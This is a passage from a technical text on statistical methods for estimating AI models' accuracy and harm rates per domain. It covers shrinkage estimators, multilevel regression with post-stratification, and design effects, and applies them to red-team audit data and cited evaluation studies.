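$$z_i \mid \theta_i \sim N(\theta_i,\, d_i),$$

$$\theta_i = x_i^{\top}\beta + v_i, \qquad v_i \sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

The first line, the sampling model, treats the direct estimate as the true rate plus sampling noise. The second line, the linking model, predicts each domain's true rate from recorded characteristics $x_i$, such as the average grade an automatic judge gave the domain's turns. It relates the domains to each other by using the same coefficients $\beta$ for all of them. The term $v_i$ is the difference between the domain's true rate and that prediction, and $\sigma$ is the typical size of these differences.

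Write $m_i = x_i^{\top}\beta$ for the prediction, and give the direct estimate a weight $\gamma$ and the prediction the remaining $1-\gamma$. The direct estimate misses the truth with variance $d_i$ and the prediction with variance $\sigma^2$. If the two errors are independent, the combination has mean squared error

$$\gamma^2 d_i + (1-\gamma)^2\sigma^2 .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\gamma$ to zero gives the best weight,

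$$\gamma_i=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+d_i}, \qquad \hat\theta_i=\gamma_i z_i+(1-\gamma_i)\,m_i ,$$

and the mean squared error is then $\gamma_i d_i$. A noisy direct estimate has a large $d_i$ and therefore moves most of the way to the prediction, which is why statisticians call the method shrinkage. The derivation uses only means and variances, and Datta and Ghosh prove that the estimator is the best linear unbiased predictor without assuming normal distributions.

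Suppose auditors find ten failures in 100 audits of one product. The direct estimate is 10%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The regression predicts 4%, and the between-domain standard deviation is 2 points. The weight on the direct estimate is $4/(4+9)=0.31$, so the combined estimate is

$$0.31\times 10\% + 0.69\times 4\% = 5.8\%,$$

with a standard error of 1.7 points. If auditors had found 40 failures in 400 audits, the direct standard error would be 1.5 points, the weight 0.64 and the estimate 7.8%.

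Shrinkage lowers the average error over many domains but can raise it for an unusual one. If this product truly fails 10% of the time, shrunken estimates from repeated samples of 100 would average 5.8%, with twice the mean squared error of the direct estimate. Shrinkage does worse than the direct estimate when the true rate is more than about 4.1 points above the prediction. Under the model, only about one product in 50 exceeds its prediction by that much, but those are the products a safety audit most needs to find. An evaluator should therefore report the direct estimates alongside the shrunken ones.

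The evaluator also has to estimate $\sigma^2$. Direct estimates scatter around the regression because the domains really differ and because each sample is noisy, so one can estimate $\sigma^2$ by subtracting the average sampling variance from the average squared distance to the regression. If the result is negative, the usual choice is $\sigma^2=0$, and every domain's estimate is then its regression prediction. A formula in Datta and Ghosh gives the error added by estimating $\sigma^2$ when all domains have the same sampling variance. With the numbers above and no predictors except the overall average, the typical error rises from 1.7 points to 1.8 with 40 domains and 2.2 with ten.

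### An early test on language models

In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) used this kind of shrinkage to estimate how accurately language models answer questions on particular topics. They called it empirical Bayes because it estimates the linking model from the same data it then shrinks. They replaced the linear regression with a more flexible machine-learning model and drew 1,000 samples from each dataset. On multiple-choice questions, the mean squared error was on average 30% lower than for direct estimates and 20% lower than for the regression predictions alone.

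The advantage was smaller for larger groups. In the median dataset, shrinkage lowered the direct estimator's error by 19% with ten questions per group and by 14% with 50. The regression alone was 10% better than the direct estimator with ten questions but 52% worse with 50. On the text-generation tasks of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, the direct estimator beat both shrinkage and the regression alone.

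The shrunken intervals were about 20% narrower than the direct ones, but their coverage guarantee is weaker. A direct 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of samples for each group separately. The shrunken intervals are guaranteed to do so only on average over all groups, so they may miss the true value much more often in an unusual group. Fogliato and colleagues warn against using them to test a claim about one group, and against using the method at all when only a few of the groups matter.

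### Smoothing estimates that already use a judge

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, shrink each domain's generalized regression estimate rather than its plain audited rate. The regression estimate already uses automatic grades to correct for an unrepresentative sample. Gao and Wakefield (2022), in *Smoothed Model-Assisted Small Area Estimation*, had built the same two-stage estimator to map measles vaccination in Nigeria.

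The automatic grades help in two places. Grades of individual units reduce the sampling variance $d_i$, and the average grade in each domain serves as a predictor $x_i$ in the linking model. Kawano and colleagues also add effects for a taxonomy, meaning a nested set of categories. With two levels, the linking model becomes

$$\theta_i=x_i^{\top}\beta+u_{c(i)}+v_i ,$$

where $c(i)$ is the broader category that contains domain $i$ and $u_{c(i)}$ is an effect shared by everything in it. An unusually high rate of helping with phishing would then raise the estimate for malware more than the estimate for medical advice. The data determine how much each level varies, so a level that makes no difference receives an effect near zero.

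Their first study estimated the accuracy of phi-4, a Microsoft model, on 34 task types from five benchmarks. The researchers already had its answers to all 9,324 questions, so they knew the true accuracies. They revealed 10% of the results at random, about 27 per task type, and repeated this 100 times. They tried three sources of automatic information: the answers of an older mathematics model, the answers of a small general model, and the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly. The table shows the root mean squared error as they add each component. An error of 0.082 means 8.2 percentage points of accuracy.

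| Estimator | Mathematics model | Small general model | Historical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Shrunk towards the overall average | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Same, starting from generalized regression | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| Domain average added as a predictor | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.061 |
| Taxonomy added | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.059 |

With the best source, the error fell from 0.082 to 0.059. Doubling the number of labels without smoothing would have lowered it to 0.056. Coverage of the 95% intervals stayed between 93% and 95%.

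Pooling alone, in the second row, lowered the mean squared error by only about 4%. This is probably because the task types range from mathematics to following instructions, and a model's accuracy differs so much between them that the overall average is a poor prediction for any one. The between-domain variance $\sigma^2$ is then large compared with $d_i$, so the shrinkage weight $\gamma_i$ is close to 1 and the estimates hardly move. A predictor that explains which task types are hard reduces the remaining variance, so each estimate can draw more on data from the other task types.

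Rare harms are likely to have the opposite problem. In the example with 40 products, a direct estimate from 25 audits has a standard error of 1.7 points when the true rate is 0.73%. If the products' true rates typically differ by half a point, pooling gives each product's own audits a weight of only 0.08. The estimates would be much steadier, but mainly because pooling would replace them with the prediction.

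The two older models had almost the same correlation with phi-4's results on individual questions, 0.31 and 0.33. Yet the general model's average score on each task type predicted phi-4's accuracy on that type far better than the mathematics model's did. The mathematics model did well on mathematics and badly on following instructions, and much of that unevenness showed up as differences between task types. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a judge's accuracy on single turns how well the judge will predict differences between products.

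### Choosing an estimator without knowing the truth

An evaluator has no complete set of labels against which to compare these estimators. Cross-validation is the usual substitute. The evaluator splits each domain's sample at random into $K$ parts, fits a candidate estimator $M$ without part $k$, and compares it with the direct estimate from part $k$ alone:

$$S_i^{\text{naive}}(M)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\hat\theta_i^{M,(-k)}-\hat\theta_i^{(k)}\right)^2 .$$

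This score is too high for most candidates because noise in the held-out estimate adds to it. Some of that noise comes from the random split. An earlier method by Dong and Li estimates this amount from the spread between the parts and subtracts it to give an adjusted score $S_i^{\text{adj}}$.

The other part of the noise comes from the sample as a whole. If the sample happens to contain too many failures, so, on average, do all its parts. The adjusted score is therefore too kind to candidates that follow the sample closely. It is too low by $d_i$ for the direct estimator, and too high by $d_i$ for a candidate that ignores the labels altogether. Kawano and colleagues correct for this with

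$$S_i^{\text{deb}}(M)=S_i^{\text{adj}}(M)-d_i+2\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\hat\theta_i,\hat\theta_i^{M}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is now the variance of the direct estimate $\hat\theta_i$. The covariance equals $d_i$ for the direct estimator and zero for a candidate that ignores the labels, so the formula repairs both cases. For a shrinkage estimator, the fitted model supplies an approximate value.

They tested the score on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 responses from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. Each combination of a model and one of three conversation types is a domain, giving 63 domains. A 10% sample contains about 108 ratings per domain. GPT-5 nano, a small language model, predicted every rating for about six dollars in total. They also used "content" variables: the length of the response, whether it answered the opening prompt, and whether the participant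 had preferred it to the alternatives.

| Estimator | Debiased score from one sample | True error over 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.90 | 2.505 |
| Generalized regression, judge | 2.75 | 2.418 |
| Smoothed, judge | 2.43 | 2.253 |
| Generalized regression, judge and content | 2.39 | 2.148 |
| Smoothed with taxonomy, judge | 2.07 | 1.943 |
| Smoothed with taxonomy, judge and content | 1.72 | 1.720 |
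| Smoothed, judge and content | 1.09 | 1.527 |

The score ranked all seven estimators correctly from a single sample. The best one lowered the error from 2.505 to 1.527 rating points, which is less than the direct estimator's error with twice as many ratings (1.684). In the quarter of domains with the least precise direct estimates, the average interval width fell from 15 points to 7. The taxonomy helped when the judge was the only source of information but hurt once the content variables were available, so an evaluator can't assume that the most elaborate model is best.

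Much of the improvement may come from one unusually informative variable, the participants' own ratings. Participants rated the responses they preferred 81.7 on average and the others 54.1, while the judge's scores for the two groups differed by only about 5 points. Logs from deployed chatbots rarely contain a human assessment so closely related to the outcome of interest.

Over the 100 samples, the naive score chose estimators as good as those chosen by the debiased one. But the debiased score overstated the error of its chosen estimator by only 7% on average, while the naive score overstated it by a factor of four. Splitting the budget evenly between a fitting sample and a checking sample also led to good choices, but overstated the error by a factor of 2.6. An evaluator therefore gains little from the correction when only picking an estimator, but needs it to decide whether the budget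 was large enough.

The PRISM score is an average of the errors in each domain, weighted by the domain's share of traffic. With the same weighting in the running example, security and chemistry turns would get only 1% of the weight, so an estimator could get the best score while doing badly on them. Weighting by severity would be more sensible for a safety audit.

These results all assume that the labelled units are a probability sample. A product can have a high observed failure rate because it fails often or because a red team chose its worst turns, and shrinkage can't separate these two causes.

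### Sharing what is known about the judge

An evaluator can also pool information about the judge's mistakes across domains without pooling the harm rates themselves. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, use labels from all the other domains to learn how the judge's scores relate to human grades. They use this relationship to rescale the judge's scores, then correct the remaining error with the target domain's own labels. Unlike shrinkage, this method guarantees a valid interval for each domain that has enough labels, even if the other domains are misleading, though the interval is then wider.

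Emmenegger and colleagues prove that, in large samples, this improves on the ordinary tuned correction only if the relationship between scores and grades is curved. Shifting or stretching the scores gains nothing, because the tuned slope already accounts for both. Any rescaling of two values is a shift and a stretch, so the evaluator needs a judge that reports graded scores rather than only yes or no.

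*Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026) applies shrinkage to the judge's biases instead. It assumes that the biases in different tasks come from a common distribution, but places no restriction on the rates themselves. The advantage for a safety audit is that a product's estimated harm rate isn't pulled towards the others just because it is exceptionally high.

### Why rare harms are harder

Fogliato and colleagues measured the accuracy of answers, and Kawano and colleagues measured accuracy and user satisfaction. None of these tests estimated a rate of harm. This matters because most ratings and accuracy figures are far from zero, while a harm rate may be so low that many domains have no failures in the sample.

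The Fay–Herriot model takes each sampling variance $d_i$ as known, but evaluators have to estimate it. When a domain's audits contain no failures, the usual variance estimate is zero. The weight $\gamma_i$ is then 1, so the estimated rate is exactly 0%, with no uncertainty. Kawano and colleagues left such domains out of their benchmark results. They dropped an average of only 0.6 of the 34 task types per sample for this reason, after excluding one that phi-4 answered perfectly. With 27 audits per domain and a harm rate of 0.73%, about 28 of the 34 would have no failures.

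Domains with failures are also a problem, because the estimated variance rises with the estimated rate, so the model discounts high estimates more than low ones. Suppose a product's true rate is 2%, the regression correctly predicts 2%, and the between-domain standard deviation is 2 percentage points. With 25 audits, there is a 60% chance of no failures, which gives an estimate of zero that the model leaves at zero. One failure gives a direct estimate of 4% with a large variance, so the model pulls it most of the way down to 2%. Over repeated samples, the model's estimate averages only 1.0%, half the true rate.

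The usual remedy, described in *Design-based composite estimation of small proportions in small domains* (2022), is to replace the noisy variances with smoothed ones from a model fitted to all the domains. In the example, an evaluator could calculate the variance from the predicted rate of 2%, whatever the audits show. This removes the bias (second row below).

| Method | Estimate with no failures in 25 | Estimate with one failure in 25 | Average over repeated samples |
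|---|---|---|---|
| Variance from the product's own audits | 0% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Variance from the predicted rate | 1.3% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Binomial model | 1.3% | 2.7% | 2.0% |

Wakefield and colleagues add a small amount of invented "phantom" data to domains that lack a usable variance estimate. They estimated how many young children in each of Zambia's 115 districts were dangerously thin for their height, a condition that affects 4.2% nationally. Three districts had no data, and 24 others had no usable variance estimate. They added one or two phantom survey clusters to each of these 24 districts, using the national rate for urban or rural areas.

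The repair changed which districts looked worst. In Lavushimanda, surveyors found 2 of 22 children affected in one cluster and 3 of 33 in the other. Both rates are 1 in 11, or 9.1%, so the estimated variance was zero. When the researchers treated the district as missing, the rest of the model gave an estimate of 5.1%, with a 22% chance that the district was among the worst fifth. With the phantom data, the estimate was 7.4% and the chance was 90%. The researchers leave open what share of domains can reasonably be repaired this way, and an audit of rare harms might have to repair most of them.

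Even with better variances, the distributions aren't normal. With a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 2 points, the linking model implies that about 16% of products have negative harm rates. In the second row of the table, the 95% interval for a product with no failures runs from −1.9% to 4.5%.

Transforming the rates can keep estimates between 0 and 1. The logit, $\log\{p/(1-p)\}$, maps proportions to the entire real line, but it is undefined for a domain with no failures. The arcsine transformation, $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, is defined at zero, and its variance is about $1/(4n)$ whatever the rate, but this approximation is poor when the expected number of failures is small.

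Transforming estimates back to rates introduces a bias. For example, two products with harm rates of 1% and 10% average 5.5%, but averaging their logits and converting back gives 3.2%. *Bias Corrected Variance Stabilizing Transformation for Small Area Estimation* (2025) derives a correction. *The Two Cultures for Prevalence Mapping* (Fuglstad, Li and Wakefield, 2021) describes a compromise that leaves the direct estimate untransformed and uses the logit only in the linking model. This method can use a direct estimate of zero, but it still needs a sampling variance.

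A binomial model does without that variance. If $y_i$ of the $n_i$ audits in domain $i$ are failures, it replaces the normal sampling model with

$$y_i\mid\theta_i\sim\text{Binomial}(n_i,\theta_i), \qquad \log\frac{\theta_i}{1-\theta_i}=x_i^{\top}\beta+v_i .$$

Finding no failures is then an ordinary result, with probability $(1-\theta_i)^{n_i}$. The last row of the table uses a simpler version, in which the products' rates follow a beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as before. This has the same effect as adding 48 imaginary audits with a failure rate of 2% to each product's data. The 95% interval for a product with no failures now runs from just above zero to about 4.9%.

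The binomial model assumes that the audits within a domain are a fair sample of it. If the evaluator oversampled risky turns, the model has to account for that, whereas a weighted direct estimate does so automatically. Wakefield and colleagues warn that binomial models can shrink estimates too much when data are sparse. In their analysis, they limit this by pulling each district's estimate towards the level of its province instead of the whole country.

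The table's example shows the same risk, since about two-thirds of each estimate comes from the prediction. A product that truly failed 10% of the time would be estimated at 4.7% on average. More audits of that product, or a judge whose grades distinguished it from the other products, would bring the estimate closer to the true rate.

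## Multilevel regression followed by post-stratification

A model of domain totals uses only domain-level information, but each audit also has a topic, a language and a type of attack that may help explain its result. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) uses these characteristics to model the result of each audit. It then predicts a failure rate for each combination of characteristics, or cell, and averages the predictions, weighting each by its cell's share of the population. Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, traces the method to a 1997 paper by Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little and calls it the default for subnational estimates.

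### A model of each audit

Let $p_i$ be the probability that audit $i$ finds harm. A simple model is

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\alpha+a_{\text{topic}[i]}+b_{\text{language}[i]}+c_{\text{attack}[i]}+d_{\text{family}[i]} .$$

A prompt family is a set of prompts that testers made by rewording or extending one original, so its members tend to succeed or fail together. Each effect multiplies the odds of failure, $p/(1-p)$, so the probability $p$ always stays between 0 and 1.

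The model is multilevel because the effects of each kind share a distribution, for example

$$b_\ell \sim N(0,\sigma_b^2)$$

for languages. This applies the shrinkage of the Fay–Herriot model to effects instead of domain rates, so a language with few audits gets an effect close to zero. Statisticians call this partial pooling, because it lies between ignoring language and estimating every language separately.

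### A cell with no audits

In the running example, 150 of the red team's 500 security audits used a jailbreak template that no real user sent, and 40 of those 150 failed. Suppose the 150 include all 50 of the security audits in languages other than English, five of which failed. The evaluator then has no audits of non-English security requests without the template, a cell that holds about 1,200 of the month's turns.

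A regression can estimate the cell's failure rate from the other cells. In English, the model failed on 10 of 350 plain security requests and on 35 of the 100 security requests that used the template. The template caused failures much less often in other languages, which suggests that the model fails less often in those languages in general. However, the model failed on 2% of advice turns in both language groups.

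Two language groups are too few to estimate $\sigma_b$, so the evaluator has to assume how much they differ. Suppose the one ordinary failure was in English, and the evaluator assumes that the effect of using another language has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. If we leave out prompt families for now, the best-fitting model multiplies the odds of failure outside English by 0.47. The odds of failure on a plain security request in English are 10 to 340, so multiplying them by 0.47 gives an estimate of 1.4% for the empty cell. The estimate would be 2.9% if the evaluator assumed no difference between languages, and 0.8% if the evaluator put no limit on the difference.

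The table applies the same model to every cell, using the population counts from the raked table.

| Cell | Turns in the month | Plain audits | Failures | Modelled failure rate | Estimated harmful turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, English | 635,800 | 150 | 1 | 0.6% | 3,670 |
| Ordinary, other | 264,200 | 50 | 0 | 0.3% | 710 |
| Advice, English | 55,400 | 200 | 4 | 2.4% | 1,340 |
| Advice, other | 34,600 | 100 | 2 | 1.1% | 400 |
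| Security, English | 8,800 | 350 | 10 | 2.9% | 250 |
| Security, other | 1,200 | 0 | none | 1.4% | 20 |

The total is 6,390 harmful turns, or 0.64%. More than two-thirds of these turns come from ordinary tasks, where the team found a single failure, so the regression hasn't removed the largest source of uncertainty.

The audits found the same failure rate for advice in both language groups, but the model estimates that the rate is twice as high in English as in other languages. The model has one language effect for all topics, and the template audits largely determine its size because they contain 40 of the 57 failures. Fifty jailbreak attempts have therefore lowered the estimate for almost 300,000 ordinary and advice turns. The evaluator could add an interaction, which gives each topic its own language effect and pulls it towards the common one. The template audits would then have less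 influence on the other topics, but the estimate for the empty cell would be less certain.

### From red-team audits to ordinary use

To apply the method to a red-team dataset, the evaluator lists every audit, including the harmless results, with its topic, language, attack type and prompt family. After fitting the model, the evaluator counts the population's turns in each cell, predicts each cell's failure rate under ordinary use, and averages the predictions, weighted by those counts. A Bayesian fit produces thousands of plausible sets of effects, called posterior draws. The evaluator repeats the prediction and averaging for each draw, and the middle 95% of the resulting overall rates form a 95% credible interval.

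The predictions use the estimated effects of topic and language, because the population table records how common each combination is. Attack type should be set to "none" if nobody in the population uses the attack. If the log shows that some users do, the population table needs another column for attack type and the attack's share of the population. Using the average attack effect from the audits would treat 30% of security users as if they had sent the jailbreak template.

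Real users write prompts that belong to none of the red team's families, so the evaluator has to average over possible families. To do this, the evaluator draws new family effects from the fitted distribution, converts each to a probability and averages the probabilities. Setting the family effect to zero instead gives the rate for a typical family, which can be far below the average. Suppose a typical family of ordinary prompts fails 0.08% of the time and the family effects have a standard deviation of 2. The average over families is then about 0.5%, more than six times as high, because a few families fail much more often than the rest. A standard deviation of 2 is plausible, given that *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* found differences of several orders of magnitude between rewordings of a query.

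This averaging assumes that users' prompts vary the same way the red team's do. If testers kept expanding the prompt families that elicited failures, the fitted distribution reflects their search more than ordinary use.

### What AI evaluators have done with such models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has released software for fitting multilevel models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to get stable estimates from fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. In the paper's first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The multilevel model gave an estimated accuracy of 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%).

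The simple average over all questions is about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance lies midway between the scores for coding and reasoning. Luettgau and colleagues say that the simple average overestimates performance, but the two figures differ only in how they weight the domains, and neither weights them by their shares of real traffic.

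They also warn that the simple averages have much narrower error bars than the model's estimates, but they compare standard errors for the averages with 95% intervals for the model. Ordinary 95% intervals calculated from the same counts would be about 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, almost the same as the model's.

The choice of prior (the distribution assumed before seeing the data) hardly matters with this many questions, but it would matter a great deal in a small audit. The prior in this example puts the standard deviation between domains at about 0.1 on the log-odds scale, whereas the two domains differ by 1.8. With 20 questions in each domain and the same observed accuracies, the prior would make the two estimates nearly equal.

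Luettgau and colleagues tested the method with scarce data on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, using ten attempts per task for each model and setting. The test included 11,650 attempts in all, so data were scarce for each task but not overall. They had no known success rates to compare with their estimates, so the test doesn't show how accurate the method is with few data points.

NIST uses similar models for the two accuracies it distinguishes, on a fixed benchmark and on the wider set of similar questions. A short calculation gives the difference between their intervals. Suppose a model attempts each of $n$ questions $R$ times. Let $\sigma_B^2$ be the variance between questions in its chance of success, and $\sigma_W^2$ the average variance between attempts at the same question. The variance of its average score is

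$$\frac{\sigma_W^2}{nR}\ \text{ for the fixed benchmark, and }\ \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{nR}\ \text{ for the wider set.}$$

More attempts per question reduce only the $\sigma_W^2$ term. Narrowing the second interval beyond a certain point takes new questions.

In the full NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) compared methods on simulated data and on 22 language models' answers to three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, the methods gave similar accuracy estimates but different intervals. For the fixed benchmark, the usual interval around a simple average is much too wide because it includes variation between questions, even though the questions are fixed. For the wider set of questions, that interval is valid, but using several attempts per question gives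 a narrower one. A multilevel model narrows it further but requires more assumptions. Some pairs of models differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not on the wider set.

The multilevel models also show where the variation in scores comes from. Language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and one about judging whether arguments are valid. Their results on the table task varied less between repeated attempts than on the argument task, but more between questions. An evaluator who can run more tests like the table task should therefore favour new questions over repeated attempts.

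Results from a red-team sample can be generalised only to other prompts that the same testers might have written. This accounts for chance variation in the prompts they wrote, but not for the difference between testers and users. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) has the same limit. It models 82,256 human ratings of harm with a separate effect for each prompt and each annotator, which allows a fair comparison of eight models on one adversarial set of prompts, but not an estimate of harm in actual use.

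### A complete example from the web

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, carried out the whole procedure, from sampling to weighting, to estimate how many web pages contain text that AI wrote or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, taken between 2019 and August 2026. They defined cells by language, text length, type of web address (such as .com or .gov) and how central the site is in the web's network of links. For cell $c$ in snapshot $k$, the share $\theta_{c,k}$ of pages with AI text follows

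$$\log\frac{\theta_{c,k}}{1-\theta_{c,k}}=\mu+\alpha^{\text{centrality}}_c+\alpha^{\text{address}}_c+\alpha^{\text{length}}_c+\alpha^{\text{language}}_c+\tau_{c,k},$$

where $\tau_{c,k}$ captures change over time.

Nobody knows for certain which pages contain AI text, so two automatic detectors replace the audit. The model corrects for their false positives and misses while estimating the shares, rather than afterwards with a Rogan–Gladen correction. The false-positive rates come from pages from before 2022, almost none of which contain AI text. The main detector flagged 4.5% of these pages that were only in English and 28.5% of those in English and another language, so a single correction for all pages would have been badly wrong.

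Weighting each cell by its number of pages gives an estimate that 23.6% of pages in the archive contained AI text in August 2026 (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). A second set of weights is based on exposure, the share of time that someone following links at random would spend on each site. The most central tier of sites holds 4.2% of pages but 30.2% of exposure, averaged over the snapshots. In August 2026, 11.6% of pages in this tier contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the least central tier.

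Visokay and colleagues don't report an overall figure weighted by exposure, but their results allow a rough estimate. The share of pages with AI text rises steadily from the most central tier to the least. If the rate within each tier is the same whether weighted by page or by exposure, the average exposure shares put the overall figure between about 16% and 21%. Weighting by exposure estimates how much of what a visitor comes across has AI text, rather than how much of the web does. Pinterest weights items by their views for the same reason.

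The study also relies on partial pooling for cells with no pages. To compare types of address fairly, the researchers gave each type the same mix of languages, lengths and centrality. With that mix, the estimate for .gov pages rises from 5.8% to 7.5%. But the combinations that occur on .gov sites cover only 22.5% of the common mix, so most of the adjusted figure comes from predictions for kinds of page the researchers never observed there.

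Such predictions depend heavily on the form of the model. Adding interactions between centrality, address and language moved the overall estimate only from 23.6% to 23.9%, but raised the estimate for .net pages from 20.4% to 24.8%. An evaluator could likewise get a stable estimate of the overall harm rate but unstable estimates for individual products.

Pages from one site often resemble each other, as prompts from one family do. The model does not include a separate effect for each site, because fitting 505,974 of them would have taken too much computation. Its intervals may therefore be too narrow.

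### Partial pooling against synthetic respondents

Kim tested partial pooling on data from a Korean survey of media use, which covered 8,675 people in 14 groups defined by sex and age. Kim drew samples of 50 to 800 people, estimated how many in each group used services such as YouTube, and compared the estimates with the known answers from the full survey. The competing methods included synthetic respondents, which are language models that answer survey questions as invented people. Kim registered the methods and the rules for comparing them before running the test.

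With 50 people, partial pooling had an average error of 8.8 percentage points, compared with 13.0 for direct estimates. With 800, the errors were 3.0 and 4.7 points. Partial pooling with 100 people was about as accurate as direct estimation would be with 384. The estimates were for individual groups, so the comparison tests the regression but not the weighting by population shares.

In another test, Kim removed all the respondents in one group and estimated its rate from the others. Partial pooling had an error of 11.1 points with 50 people and 4.6 with 800. Synthetic answers used as a prior for each group had an error of 14.4 points at both sizes. The reason is visible in the formula. If the synthetic rate for group $j$ is $p_{0j}$ and the prior counts as $\kappa$ respondents, the estimate after observing $y_j$ users among $n_j$ people is

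$$\frac{y_j+\kappa\,p_{0j}}{n_j+\kappa}.$$

With nobody observed in the group, this equals $p_{0j}$, however much data the other groups supply.

The synthetic answers were more useful as a predictor inside the multilevel model, where the observed groups determine how much weight the answers get. Answers from Google's Gemini reduced the error for a missing group to 8.3 points with 50 people. Kim devised this combination after the registered test, so the result is exploratory. It suggests that an evaluator should enter simulated users or a judge's average grades as predictors rather than as fixed guesses for each cell.

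These missing groups were fairly easy to predict, because people of the same age and the other sex remained in the sample. The rate of harmful behaviour in a language that the red team never tested on any topic would be harder to predict, because the model would have to rely on the average language effect.

The intervals were less reliable than the estimates. Partial pooling's 95% intervals contained the full-survey value 86% of the time with 50 people and only 82% with 800. More data narrowed the intervals but did not remove the bias caused by the model's simplifications. With 100 people, coverage was 68% in the quarter of cases where usage was closest to 0% or 100%. Kim did not establish why coverage was so low in these cases, but harm rates are nearly always close to 0%.

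### What posterior predictive checks can detect

A posterior predictive check simulates new datasets from the fitted model and compares them with the real one, which can reveal that the model doesn't fit the data. On most tasks in the GAIA data, agents either passed all ten attempts or failed all ten. A model that gave every task a 50% chance of success would produce such a result on only about one task in 500, so a check would expose the poor fit. Luettgau and colleagues list these checks in their workflow but don't demonstrate one. They instead scored models on how well they predict new data, and a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own chance of success, scored best.

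Checks have little power when failures are few. The model in the running example predicts 1.1 failures among the 100 advice audits outside English, and the team found two. About a third of simulated datasets would contain at least two failures, so the check does not indicate a poor fit, even though the modelled rate is little more than half the observed rate.

More data can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same observations. In the web study, a rise in flagged pages could mean more AI text or more false positives. Visokay and colleagues assume that the detectors' error rates changed once, after 2021. In a pilot on part of the data, they instead let the false-positive rate drift gradually. The two versions fitted about equally well, but with drift, the estimated share of pages with AI text at the end of the series ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they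 allowed. Comparing fits did rule out a version in which the share stayed constant, at an estimated 5.2%.

A red team's choice of requests causes the same problem. If the testers chose the nastier requests within each cell, a model could reproduce all 57 failures and still overstate the rate in use, because every check compares the model with the audits the testers chose. Audits from another source could expose the error. For example, if the failure rate for English security turns is 2.9%, a random sample of 300 such turns from the log should contain about nine failures.

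## Design effects and the effective size of the sample

A thousand audits can give as little information as a few hundred, either because the estimate depends heavily on a few of them or because many of them largely repeat each other. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, a term Leslie Kish coined in 1965. Kalton, Brick and Lê define it in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* as the variance of an estimate under the actual design, divided by its variance under simple random sampling of the same size. The effective sample size is the number of audits divided by the design effect.

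In the running example, weighting the red team's 1,000 audits to match the month's traffic gives a standard error of 0.45 percentage points, about what 350 randomly drawn turns would give. But that calculation treats the audits as independent, which is rarely true of a red team's prompts.

### Clusters of similar audits

A cluster is a group of audits that share something that affects the result, such as prompts built from one template, repeated responses to one prompt, or turns from one user. Suppose $n$ audits fall into clusters of $m$ each. Every outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, two outcomes in the same cluster have correlation $\rho$, and outcomes in different clusters are uncorrelated. Each audit has $m-1$ partners in its cluster, and each of these pairs adds a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$. The variance of the average is therefore

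$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2+n(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\right]=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right].$$

The last bracket is the design effect. It equals 1 when $\rho=0$ and $m$ when $\rho=1$, in which case a whole cluster counts as one audit. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, it is 1.9, so 1,000 audits give about as much precision as 526 independent ones. Kaur calculates that it is 3.4 with 25 prompts per template and the same correlation.

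For a rare failure, a correlation of $\rho=0.1$ between prompts in the same family is a strong link. Suppose ordinary prompts fail at a rate of $p=0.5\%$. If one prompt in a family has failed, the chance that another member fails is $p+\rho(1-p)$, or about 10%, which is roughly 20 times the usual rate.

New templates add more information than new prompts from existing templates. Doubling the number of prompts per template in this example would raise the effective size from 526 to 690, while doubling the number of templates would raise it to 1,053. With 100 templates, the effective size can't exceed $100/\rho$, or 1,000, however many prompts the team writes. Zhang and Martinez found the same kind of ceiling for a judge's repeated verdicts.

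When clusters differ in size, Kalton and colleagues replace $m$ with $\sum_c m_c^2/\sum_c m_c$, an average that gives large clusters more weight. In the running example, 150 of the audits share one jailbreak template. If the other 850 come from 85 families of ten, the plain average cluster size is 11.6 but the weighted average is 31. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect for the raw failure rate is then 4.0, rather than the 2.1 given by the plain average. The template matters much less to the traffic-weighted estimate because its audits have almost no weight there.

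A red-teamer who adapts each prompt to the model's last answer creates even stronger dependence. Kaur argues that a hundred such prompts count as one trial, and that an independent replication requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over.

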